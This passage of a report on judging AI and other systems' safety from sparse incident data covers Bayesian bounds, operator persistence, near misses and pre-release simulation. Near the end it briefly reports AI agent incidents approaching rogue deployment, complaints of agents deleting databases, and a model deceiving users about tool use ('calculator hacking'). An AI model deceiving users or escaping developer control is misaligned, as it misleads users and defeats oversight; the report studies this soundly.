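2. Moving the middle rate's probability to the rate above the limit always lowers confidence in the claim, so the worst case has only two possible rates.
3. Each of the two rates then moves to wherever it does the claim most harm.

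If the record is clean, the worst good rate is exactly ε, because a system that only just meets its target is the least likely to have a clean record. The worst bad rate is just above p, because a system that only just misses the limit is the most likely to get through without an incident. After n miles without an incident, confidence in the claim is at least:

θ × e^(−εn) / (θ × e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pn))

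Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND study of self-driving cars. The limit p is the human death rate from that study, and the developer's target is 100 times lower. These are the distances needed for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers:

| Method | Confidence beforehand that the cars meet the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test (RAND) | Not used | 275 million |
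| Conservative Bayesian | 90% | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian | 10% | 476 million |

The differences follow from the formula. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the clean record only has to multiply them by 2.1. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so the record has to multiply them by 171. Unlike a classical 95% confidence level, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that these cars are safe enough.

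The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from being 90% sure, before any road testing, that the cars are 100 times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues think simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could justify strong confidence because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The theorem doesn't help anyone who doubts that argument. This statement of belief also can't support a claim that the cars are better than their target, however long their clean record.

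#### When the company blames bad luck

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose car kills someone after a long clean record. The company finds no fault in the design, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. Under their theorem, a fleet that had just completed the 69 million miles would need to drive about 1.5 billion more without another death to regain 95% confidence. A classical test, which originally required 275 million miles, would require only about 160 million more.

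The conservative figure is so high because a death changes which prior is the least favourable. Under the new one, cars that meet the target are almost perfect, so a death is nearly impossible unless the cars have missed it. How close to perfect they are depends on the floor, the lowest death rate the prior allows, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10^15 miles. Raising it to one per 10^12 miles cuts the extra distance from 1.5 billion miles to about 850 million. Nobody has data on rates that low, so the figure is a weak basis for a decision about a real fleet.

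The same thing happens with the company's 5 incidents. Suppose that, before seeing them, a regulator was 80% confident that the company's rate was at most 1 a year, and sure that it was at least 0.5. The least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs gives less than a 1% chance that the policy is sound. The most favourable gives 100%, because the regulator never said how much of the other 20% lay between 1 and 2. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the gap between such bounds measures how much the unstated part of the prior matters. Here the conclusion depends almost entirely on that part. The regulator can narrow the gap by stating more beliefs, and with enough of them the result approaches that of an ordinary prior.

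### How cautious assumptions produce optimistic results

A prior that looks pessimistic can make the regulator more confident in the policy, so it can't safely replace the theorem. Suppose the regulator is 80% confident that the company's rate is 1 incident a year and, to be cautious, assigns the other 20% to a rate of 20 a year. After one year without incidents, the regulator would be almost certain that the policy is sound, because a policy that bad would very probably have led to an incident. If the regulator instead assigns the other 20% to a rate just above the tolerable 2 a year, its confidence rises only to 92%.

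Zhao and colleagues describe a more technical version of this mistake. The least favourable prior for estimating the average death rate differs from the one for showing that the rate is below a limit. Using either in place of the other makes the results too optimistic. The regulator therefore has to decide exactly what to claim before looking for the worst case.

Missing detail in the record can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 work on data fidelity examines a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by stopping the car needlessly or by missing a danger. An assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets its accuracy target. As long as the monitor has not failed, the number of correct decisions needed is the same whether or not the record distinguishes the two types of failure. After one failure, the numbers differ greatly. In one case, a monitor that failed once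 after about 900 billion correct decisions would need another 10 trillion to regain the assessor's confidence. Ignoring the type of failure would reduce the calculated requirement to about a thousandth of that.

That figure assumes the assessor can set a lower bound on the rate of each type of failure. If the assessor can set one only for the total rate, no number of correct decisions is enough. The assessor's stated beliefs then allow for a good monitor that misses dangers but never stops the car needlessly. The least favourable prior assumes that every good monitor is like this, so one needless stop rules out all good monitors. An assessor who did not know which type of failure had occurred would never notice the problem.

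This extreme result comes from the worst-case prior, not from anything known about real monitors. Incident reports should still record how the system failed, and an assessor who lacks that detail should not assume that leaving it out is the cautious choice. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two types and reporting the lowest.

A record without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system if failures may be linked. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied assessors who doubt that each use of a system is independent of the last. To such assessors, a very long run without failures might mean that the system is safe, or that it has been operating in easy conditions and will fail repeatedly when they change. In the worst case, the second explanation becomes more likely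 relative to the first as the run gets longer.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Suppose the company tightens its release rule after the 5 incidents and has 1 incident in the following year. The regulator has to decide how much the first year still counts. With the critic's prior, there are three simple options:

| Treatment of the first year | Evidence used | Estimated yearly rate | Probability of a flaw |
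|---|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 6 incidents in 2 years | 3.2 | 87% |
| Half weight | 3.5 incidents in 1.5 years | 2.75 | 71% |
| Discard it | 1 incident in 1 year | 2.0 | 42% |

Full pooling assumes that the new rule made no difference. If we discard the first year, we treat its data as irrelevant to the second, although the same people may be running the same system. Discarding may be justified in some cases. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that redesigning a car after a fatal failure could make the earlier data obsolete. But this holds only if the redesign fixed the cause, and the company should have to show that it did.

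Half weight is a compromise, but it's hard to justify 50% over 30% or 70%. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues replace the weight with the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, which an engineer can try to estimate. They treat the two versions' rates as separate unknowns and again find the least favourable prior.

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to give 95% confidence in it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, even though the assessor now has more evidence.

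This happens because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its target, but stated no such direct confidence in the new one. If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, the least favourable prior has three possibilities. There is a 70% chance that both versions meet the target, a 10% chance that both are only just worse than human drivers, and a 20% chance that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is not good enough. The old version's clean record makes the second possibility less likely, but is no evidence against the third. If that record is long enough, the third possibility even becomes more likely relative to the first, and the new version needs more miles instead of fewer. An assessor with good direct evidence about the new version should state it separately.

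*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of reusing evidence from winter driving when a car moves to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets its target in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this case, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of more winter driving levels off. The system stays the same, so the example probably overstates how useful an old record would be after a change of software or release rule.

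### Expanding use as confidence grows

A developer rarely has to justify a system's whole lifetime of use at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had made over 62 million flights, while tests before certification might cover only about 1,000. Those tests could never support confidence in tens of millions of flights, but they might support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. The record from those months then helps to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

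Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast such an expansion can go. Their assessor states only a prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The worst case is then a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause harm soon. The results depend only on how long the next period is compared with the clean record. For 95% confidence that the next period will also be free of accidents, a prior of 92% allows further use equal to five times the system's use so far. A prior of 82% allows an amount equal to the use so far, and a prior of 50% allows a fifth of it.

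A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. In one of their examples, 5 vehicles operate for two years, or 120 vehicle-months, without an accident. With a 92% prior, that supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the same 5 vehicles ten years. If the company instead adds 10 vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only about 10 months. Adding 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that keeps the allowance above 15 months throughout.

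This approach suits rare, catastrophic events, but not the company's policy, which everyone expects to lead to some incidents. It also depends heavily on the prior. If the 92% is right, the chance of any accident over all the stages is at most 8%, but having no accidents in the early stages is poor evidence that it is right.

Other researchers include the decision to expand in the calculation. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026), the assessor approves landing software if the posterior probability that it is good enough passes an upper threshold, rejects it if that probability falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps testing. Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend recalculating confidence at each stage of a rollout and again after software updates. The right thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which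 a later section covers.

### Whether the prior decides the answer

The best argument for Bayesian methods is that a sparse record is rarely the only evidence. The regulator of the company with 5 incidents may also have an audit, test results and the records of similar products. A significance test on the 5 incidents leaves all of these out. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates how well machine-learning components perform in different driving situations, makes a similar case for autonomous driving, where waiting for enough catastrophic events is impractical.

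The regulator can also update the posterior at any time, whatever the plan for stopping was. This does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate, because the limit on false alarms depends on the prior. A regulator who starts with a 50% probability that the policy is bad, and acts when that reaches 95%, needs a likelihood ratio of 19 and will wrongly flag at most about 5% of sound policies. With a 90% prior, a ratio of 2.1 is enough, and the limit rises to 47%.

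The main objection is that the prior determines the answer, and that a regulator could choose one to reach a verdict already made. With 5 incidents this is largely true. A "neutral" prior does not solve the problem, because no prior is neutral. Even a uniform prior, which treats every probability of a death per mile from 0 to 1 as equally likely, puts a 99% chance on the cars killing someone more often than once every 100 miles. Zhao and colleagues found that this prior requires almost exactly the same number of clean miles as RAND's classical test.

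An analysis should report results for a range of priors so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice. Disagreement over the prior matters only if defensible priors lead to different decisions. In that case, the incident record is too short to settle the question, and the regulator should say so.

A regulator can also work backwards and report how likely someone must have thought a flaw was beforehand to reach a given conclusion. After the company's 5 incidents, anyone who gave a flaw at least a 19% chance before the year began should now think it more likely than not. Someone would need to have started the year 81% sure of a flaw to be 95% sure now.

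## Whether a poor record persists

One company's 5 incidents in a year are not enough to show whether its policy is flawed, but other operators' records can help. Luck does not carry over from one year to the next, so an operator that was just unlucky should return to its usual number of incidents. A flawed policy will keep causing too many incidents until someone changes it. If operators with poor records one year tend to have poor records the next, the differences between operators are probably not all due to luck. The stronger this tendency, known as persistence, the more a single bad year should count.

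### The worst record among many

Attention usually falls on the operator with the worst record. An operator with a sound policy that averages 2 incidents a year will have 5 or more in 5.3% of years. But if 20 operators all have such policies, the chance that at least one of them has 5 or more in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.053)^20, or about 66%. So in about two years out of three, journalists could report on an operator whose alarming record was due only to bad luck.

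A regulator can allow for this by raising the threshold until the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the industry is at most 5%, but this greatly reduces the test's power to detect a bad policy.

| Operators, all with sound policies | Chance that at least one has 5 or more incidents | Threshold for at most 5% false alarms in the industry | Chance of catching a policy that averages 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
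| 1 | 5% | 6 | 21% |
| 5 | 24% | 7 | 11% |
| 20 | 66% | 8 | 5% |
| 50 | 93% | 9 | 2% |

US Air had the worst record of the large US domestic airlines between 1987 and 1996. According to NEXTOR (1998), an aviation research centre, if fatal crashes had struck these airlines at random, there would have been an 11% chance that the unluckiest had a share as lopsided as US Air's. Its record is therefore some evidence against US Air, but much weaker evidence than it seems when viewed alone.

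Waiting for a second year of data works better than raising the threshold. The regulator doesn't use that data to choose the operator, so it doesn't have to correct for the choice. A sound operator singled out for its 5 incidents in the first year has a 5.3% chance of having 5 or more in the second, however many operators the regulator chose from. A flawed operator that averages 4 a year has a 37% chance.

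### From two years of records to an estimate

Persistence analysis uses all the operators, not only the worst. Suppose they have equal exposure and average 2 incidents each in the first year, with a variance of about 3. The dispersion, which is the variance divided by the average, is then about 1.5. If every operator had the same true rate, it should be close to 1, but chance alone would produce a dispersion this high about 7% of the time with 20 operators and about 4% of the time with 30.

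High dispersion can come from clustering as well as from some policies being worse than others. The regulator therefore ranks the operators by their first-year records and checks whether the same ones do badly in the second year. A poor record will persist if it reflects a lasting difference, but not if it came from a cluster of incidents caused by a defect that the operator has since fixed.

The size of the lasting differences follows from the variance. Chance contributes 2 of the 3, which leaves a true variance of 1. The true rates then have a standard deviation of 1 incident a year, so most of them lie between about 1 and 3. An operator's records in two years have only the true rate in common, so the correlation between them should be:

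expected correlation = true variance / (true variance + average)

Here that is 1 / (1 + 2), or one third. If the observed correlation is close to one third, lasting differences can explain the extra variance. If it is close to zero, the extra variance probably came from clustering or some other cause that lasted only a year.

The last step is to shrink each record towards the average:

expected incidents next year = average + correlation × (record − average)

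An operator with 5 incidents, 3 above the average of 2, should expect 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 3 next year. One with no incidents should expect about 1.3. Updating a gamma prior gives the same estimates if a is the average squared divided by the true variance and b is the average divided by the true variance. Here a is 4 and b is 2, and the prior comes from the industry's records rather than from opinion.

Even after its estimate is shrunk to 3, the operator with 5 incidents probably has a true rate above the tolerable 2 a year. Under this prior, the probability is 85%, compared with 43% for operators in general. The estimate needs no correction for selection, because it is the same whether the regulator picked the operator at random or because it was the worst of 20. But it depends on the estimated variance in true rates, which is rough with only 20 operators. If all the policies were equally good,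 the right forecast would be 2.

### How many operators the test needs

To detect a correlation r with 5% false alarms and 80% power, the regulator needs approximately this many operators:

operators needed = 3 + (2.49 / (½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))))²

The 2.49 is the same figure as in the one-time test. For a correlation of one third, the formula gives about 55 operators. Longer periods reduce the number needed because luck averages out while the true rates stay the same. If each period lasts t years, the expected correlation in this example is t / (t + 2).

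| Length of each period | Expected correlation | Operators needed | Estimated yearly rate for an operator averaging 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.33 | 55 | 3.0 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 24 | 3.5 |
| 4 years | 0.67 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 0.83 | 8 | 4.5 |

Too few companies develop frontier AI models for a useful test across developers. With five developers, the formula gives a length of more than 30 years for each period. With three, even an identical ranking in both periods would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce it one time in six. Splitting each developer's record by product or customer creates more records to compare, but there would still be only three or five safety policies.

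The method is better suited to companies that deploy AI systems, such as hospitals or delivery fleets, if there are dozens of them and they report incidents the same way. A regulator can still compare a single developer's unrelated products. If one release rule covers two products and both have poor records, the rule becomes a more likely cause than a defect in either product.

### Accidents in factories

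The method began with *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920), in which Greenwood and Yule asked whether some munitions workers were prone to accidents or only unlucky. For one group, 648 women who made high-explosive shells, they counted accidents over five weeks.

| Accidents | Women observed | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risks differed |
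|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The Poisson distribution in the third column predicts too few women with no accidents and far too few with three or more. For the last column, Greenwood and Yule assumed that each woman had her own constant risk and that these risks followed a gamma distribution, which leads to the negative binomial. The average number of accidents was 0.46 and the variance was 0.69, so the true variance in risk was about 0.23. The expected correlation between two such periods is again about one third.

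A good fit does not show why the records differ. Greenwood and Yule also considered that having one accident might change a worker's later risk, for example by making her nervous. They could not find a convenient formula for the general case, but one version of this idea leads to the same negative binomial distribution. For an AI company, the equivalent would be an incident that makes the next one more likely by diverting the safety team.

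*Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents* (Newbold, 1927) compared the same workers' accidents in two periods. The data covered 16,188 injuries, mostly minor, among 8,962 workers in 39 groups. Of the 11 groups tested for persistence, two had negligible correlations and nine had correlations between about 0.2 and 0.6. Earlier research on munitions workers had found correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between consecutive three-month periods. Most of the correlations were close to what would be expected if each worker's risk stayed constant.

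Some of that persistence could have come from the jobs, since a worker at a more dangerous machine would have more accidents in both periods. Newbold checked this in four groups whose factory also treated injuries that happened at home. Workers with more accidents at home tended to have more at work, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3, and the factory's machines cannot explain that.

Newbold also shows how a short record can hide real differences. Among 134 miners, 103 made no sickness claims in a year, 27 made one and 4 made two, exactly as a Poisson distribution predicts. Newbold was still confident that differences would appear over a longer period. When counts are this low, chance variation can obscure real differences, so a regulator should not conclude that all operators are equally safe because one year's counts fit a Poisson distribution.

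### Fund managers

Investment funds offer far more data than accidents, and researchers have argued for decades over luck and skill in their records. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) studied 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the 582 that had closed by the end. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by their return in the previous year. The returns of the best and worst groups differed by 24 percentage points in the year used for sorting, but by only about 8 points in the next. The gap shrank by about two-thirds, as it did in the example with 20 operators.

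Most of the remaining 8 points had little to do with skill. Carhart attributed 4.6 points to the types of shares the funds held, including shares that had risen the year before and tended to keep rising for a while. Fees accounted for 0.7 points and trading costs for 1 point. Persistently bad funds were easier to find than persistently good ones. Almost all of the unexplained difference lay between the worst group and the second worst, and more than 80% of the funds in the top group dropped out of it each year, compared with the 90% expected from luck alone.

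Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for the original period but found no significant persistence between 1994 and 2018. A regulator who estimates how much to shrink safety records should therefore redo the estimate as the industry changes.

Fama and French (2010) argue in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that ranking funds on one year's performance mostly ranks their luck, so a persistence test can miss real skill. They instead used the whole history of each of 3,156 funds, subtracting the fund's average return beyond a market benchmark to leave a record with realistic ups and downs but no skill. They then drew months at random from these records to create 10,000 artificial histories, and compared the spread of results with the real one.

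Before fees, the real funds had more extreme results at both ends than the simulations based on luck alone. After adjusting for how variable each fund's returns were, the worst 5% of real funds scored below −2.19, compared with −1.71 in the average simulation. The best 5% scored above 2.04, compared with 1.68. Fama and French estimated that true skill had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. A regulator could run the same test on incidents by assigning every operator the industry's average rate, simulating a year thousands of times and checking how often the simulated spread is at least as wide as the real one.

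That simulation can exaggerate the effect of luck. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that funds with short histories sometimes had very few months in the simulated data. This produced extreme scores, so the test often failed to detect funds that really did outperform. One of their remedies is to include only funds with a minimum history, such as 60 months. New AI operators with little exposure could distort a safety comparison in the same way.

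### Airlines

Airlines are a closer comparison for AI because their worst incidents are rare. *Airline Safety*, a 1979 study of fatal accidents at 58 airlines, found that the records of 18 US domestic airlines differed less than would be expected from chance alone. Among 40 international airlines, the differences were large and statistically significant.

*Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ranks eight large US airlines by their passengers' risk of death in each of three overlapping decades. The first and last decades, 1974–1983 and 1984–1993, have no years in common. The airlines that ranked second and third in the first decade fell to seventh and eighth in the last, while the eighth rose to third. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.57, which is within the range expected by chance for eight airlines.

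This is good evidence that passengers could not use such rankings to choose an airline, but weak evidence that all eight airlines were equally safe, because a test on eight operators has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.8 or higher. The rankings are also partly arbitrary, because four of the airlines had no deaths in the first decade and the study ranked them by their number of flights.

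Differences between groups of airlines were easier to find but harder to interpret. NEXTOR puts the risk of death on domestic jet flights between 1987 and 1996 at 1 in 8 million for airlines from developed countries and 1 in 500,000 for those from developing countries. On routes between the two groups of countries, where they compete, the risk was 1 in 600,000 for both kinds of airline. MIT researcher Arnold Barnett concluded in INFORMS's *Head to Head, No Proof Major Airlines Are Safer* (1999) that travellers may gain nothing by favouring some airlines over others.

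The comparison on shared routes is based on the equivalent of only nine crashes in which everyone died, so it could easily miss a twofold difference. Still, it shows how an operator's poor record can persist because of the conditions it works in. A hospital that uses a diagnostic AI on sicker patients may have more incidents every year even if its policy is sound. A regulator should therefore compare operators on similar tasks before blaming the policy.

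### Why a new rule seems to work

Companies and regulators usually introduce new rules after a bad year. The next year will probably be better whether or not the rules have any effect, because the bad year was partly due to bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In the example industry, an operator with 5 incidents should expect 3 the next year, a fall of 40%, even if it changes nothing. It has a 79% chance of having fewer than 5, so a useless rule would appear to work about four times out of five. Even a harmful rule that raised the operator's expected incidents from 3 to 4 would usually be followed by a year with fewer than 5 incidents.

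Whole industries have the same problem. Barnett writes in *Airlines as Baseball Players* that if fatal air accidents average one a year, three or more will happen in 8% of years. After such a year, there is a 92% chance that the next will have fewer than three, even if regulators do nothing.

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to leave the bad year out of the "before" period and use earlier years, or the shrunken estimate of 3, instead. If the operator then has 3 incidents after adopting the rule, there is no sign that the rule helped. A developer without comparable competitors has no industry average to shrink towards, so it has to rely on its own earlier record.

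A comparison group is more reliable than a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a regulator takes operators that all had 5 incidents and randomly assigns half of them to adopt a new rule that halves the incident rate. The operators without the rule would then average 3 incidents, and those with it would average 1.5. A before-and-after comparison would show a 70% reduction under the rule, while comparing the two groups would show the correct 50%.

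Few industries have enough operators with equally bad years, so including all operators is usually better. If operators average 2 incidents a year under the old rule and 1 under the new one, 18 operators in each group would produce in one year the 54 incidents needed to detect a halving. In practice, somewhat more operators would be needed because their true rates differ.

If every operator has to adopt the rule eventually, the regulator can stagger its introduction. A third of the operators might start each year, with those still waiting as the comparison group. This also separates the effect of the rule from changes that affect everyone, such as a new definition of a reportable incident. The regulator should draw lots for the order of adoption, because if the worst operators went first, regression to the mean would make the rule look effective even if it had no effect. If the worst operators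 cannot wait, the regulator should leave them out of the comparison.

### What can hide or imitate persistence

Persistence disappears when operators fix their policies. An operator that fixed a flawed policy after a bad year looks the same in the second year as one that was only unlucky. If half the operators changed their policies so much that their new incident rates were unrelated to their old ones, the expected correlation in the example would fall from one third to one sixth, and detecting it would take about 220 operators instead of 55. A regulator can reduce the problem by recording when each operator changed its policy and testing persistence only across periods without major changes.

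The comparison also fails if it includes only operators that are still running. In Carhart's data, the funds with the lowest returns were the most likely to close, and a database of surviving funds would have left out almost a third of all the funds. AI operators with bad records may also withdraw, as Cruise did in 2023. If the worst operators leave after the first year, those that remain have more similar policies, and persistence looks weaker than it was. The regulator's data should still include the operators that left, with their incidents and exposure up to the day they stopped.

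Shared causes make a group of operators less informative than its size suggests. If 30 of 55 operators build on the same AI model, and that model has a lasting defect, all 30 may have poor records in both years. The persistence is real, but the model developer's policy may be at fault rather than the operators' policies. Fama and French allowed for funds rising and falling together by drawing the same months for every fund in each simulation. A regulator can also compare operators that use the same model, which removes the model's own effect.

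Finally, reporting habits also persist, so an operator that records every minor incident will look worse each year than one that records few. Newbold considered this explanation for a related finding, that workers with more accidents also visited the factory's ambulance room more often for minor illnesses. The link was strongest in the factory that most strictly punished workers for not reporting accidents, so Newbold thought reporting habits were unlikely to explain all of it. AI regulators rarely have such a check, so when an operator's record stays poor, they may have reason to audit how it reports incidents before they judge its policies.

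## Learning from near misses and pre-release tests

Comparing operators does not help a company that has no comparable competitors, and its own incidents take years to accumulate. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are usually more common than incidents, and pre-release tests can produce as many events as the developer is willing to pay for. Both can cut the wait from years to weeks, but only if these events predict harmful ones under both of the policies the regulator is trying to tell apart.

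### How near misses shorten the wait

Suppose the company has 20 near misses for every incident. A sound policy then leads to 40 near misses a year and a flawed one to 80. The one-time test for a doubling needs a record long enough that a sound policy would average about 9 events. That takes about 4.5 years of incident data or 12 weeks of near-miss data.

The saving disappears if the flaw lies in what happens after an error. Suppose the company weakens its monitoring rule, and staff no longer stop some errors in time. The system still makes 42 dangerous errors a year, but 4 now cause harm instead of 2. The incident rate has doubled, while near misses have fallen from 40 to 38.

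The company cannot use its own record to check the link between errors and incidents without losing the time it saved by counting errors instead of waiting for incidents. Detecting a doubling in the share of errors that become incidents takes about as many incidents as detecting a doubling in the incident rate. Evidence for the link therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as other operators' records or an engineering model of how errors become incidents.

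Near misses are still useful when their link to incidents is known only roughly. Suppose the regulator is confident that the number of near misses per incident differs between policies by a factor of at most 1.5. A policy with the tolerable 2 incidents a year could then have up to 60 near misses a year, so to show that a policy is bad, the regulator has to show that its true near-miss rate is above 60. If the true rate is 80, this takes about 13 months. If the factor could be as high as 2, a tolerable policy could also have 80 near misses a year, and no amount of near-miss data could show that the policy is bad.

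### Nuclear precursors

Nuclear regulators weight each near miss by how close it came to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Its staff review inspection reports and plant operators' event reports, and calculate a conditional core damage probability for each event that might qualify as a precursor. This is the chance that the event would have ended in severe damage to the reactor core, given what had already failed. The NRC calculates it by mapping the observed failures onto the accident sequences in its risk models.

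Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. Core damage would also require the second generator to fail (a 1 in 50 chance) and the operators to fail to restore power in time (a 1 in 20 chance), so the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 1,000. For equipment that was faulty for a while, NRC staff instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. The NRC calls an event or fault a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

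Adding up the conditional probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many accidents the industry should have expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 passed the lowest threshold. The last column uses the bottom of each range, so it shows the least each group could contribute.

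| Conditional probability of core damage | Events | Minimum contribution to expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 0.0001 |

Three events contribute 0.3 of the total of 0.36, while the 236 mildest add less than 0.02. A plain count of precursors therefore mostly counts the events that contribute least. Weighting the events corrects this, but the estimate then depends on a few of them, so chance affects it almost as much as it affects a count of accidents.

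The weights are also only as accurate as the risk model. If the model leaves out some route to an accident, events on that route get too low a probability or none.

Even with weights, precursors are too rare to judge a single plant by. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) identified six nationwide that year. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim has always been to evaluate risk across all operating plants. In 1999 the NRC had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. The 26 in the table over 37 years average 0.7 a year, and at that rate chance alone would produce two or more in about 16% of years.

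AI has the beginnings of such a record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a group that evaluates AI models, marks the incidents whose severity came close to what a minimal "rogue deployment" (AI agents running outside their developer's control) would have required. The agents did not take effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence in any of the catalogued incidents, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A developer would have to estimate how often its monitoring fails to turn such a list into a precursor analysis, just as nuclear engineers estimate how often a backup generator fails to start.

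### Fixed ratios of minor to serious accidents

A simpler approach assumes a fixed ratio between minor and serious accidents. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every accident with a major injury, there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that cutting minor accidents would cut serious ones in proportion. Critics say that minor and serious accidents often have different causes, so the ratio varies with the hazard.

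Suppose 36 of the company's 40 near misses each year are deleted files that staff restore from backups, and deletions lead to 0.2 incidents a year. The other 4 are leaks of private data that staff contain in time, and leaks lead to 1.8 incidents a year. The company then prevents two-thirds of the deletions, but leaks double. Near misses fall by half, from 40 to 20, while incidents rise from 2 a year to almost 3.7. The company would have seen the rise in leaks if it had counted each kind of near miss separately.

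The ratio also depends on which incidents people report. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, or about one in 30. Nobody verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a lost database than about a small annoyance, so the true share of severe cases could be much lower.

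### Takeovers in test cars

Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver record each time the human takes over. Takeovers are far more common than serious crashes, and their rate per mile has tended to fall as test fleets have driven more. Zhao and colleagues accept that many takeovers are near misses and that studying them helps engineers find and fix faults, but argue that a falling rate does not show that the cars are safe.

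One reason is that the number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car. Some drivers take over needlessly because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic, and some dangerous moments pass without anyone noticing. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention. Suppose a car has 100 dangerous moments per million miles and its driver takes over in 90 of them. After several updates it has 110, but the driver is paying less attention and takes over in only 60% of them, or 66. Takeovers have fallen by 27% even though the car has become more dangerous.

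The other reason is that a falling trend does not make every update an improvement. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models of software reliability to 51 months of takeover data from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and found them useful for planning further tests. But a safety decision concerns the version on the road now, and if the latest update made the car worse, a forecast from the earlier trend will miss that until new failures occur. Publishing takeover rates as a measure of safety also gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of making their cars safer.

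### Simulating a release before it happens

Before releasing a new model, a developer can also estimate how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of doing this at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate their forecasts were.

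They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which reuses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was correct 54% of the time on the same categories. Across all 20 categories, including those that the existing test does not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes.

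The forecasts of actual rates were less accurate. They were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so a forecast that misbehaviour will double is compatible with almost no change. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing the results, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though it did do better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

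The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which OpenAI can reduce. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

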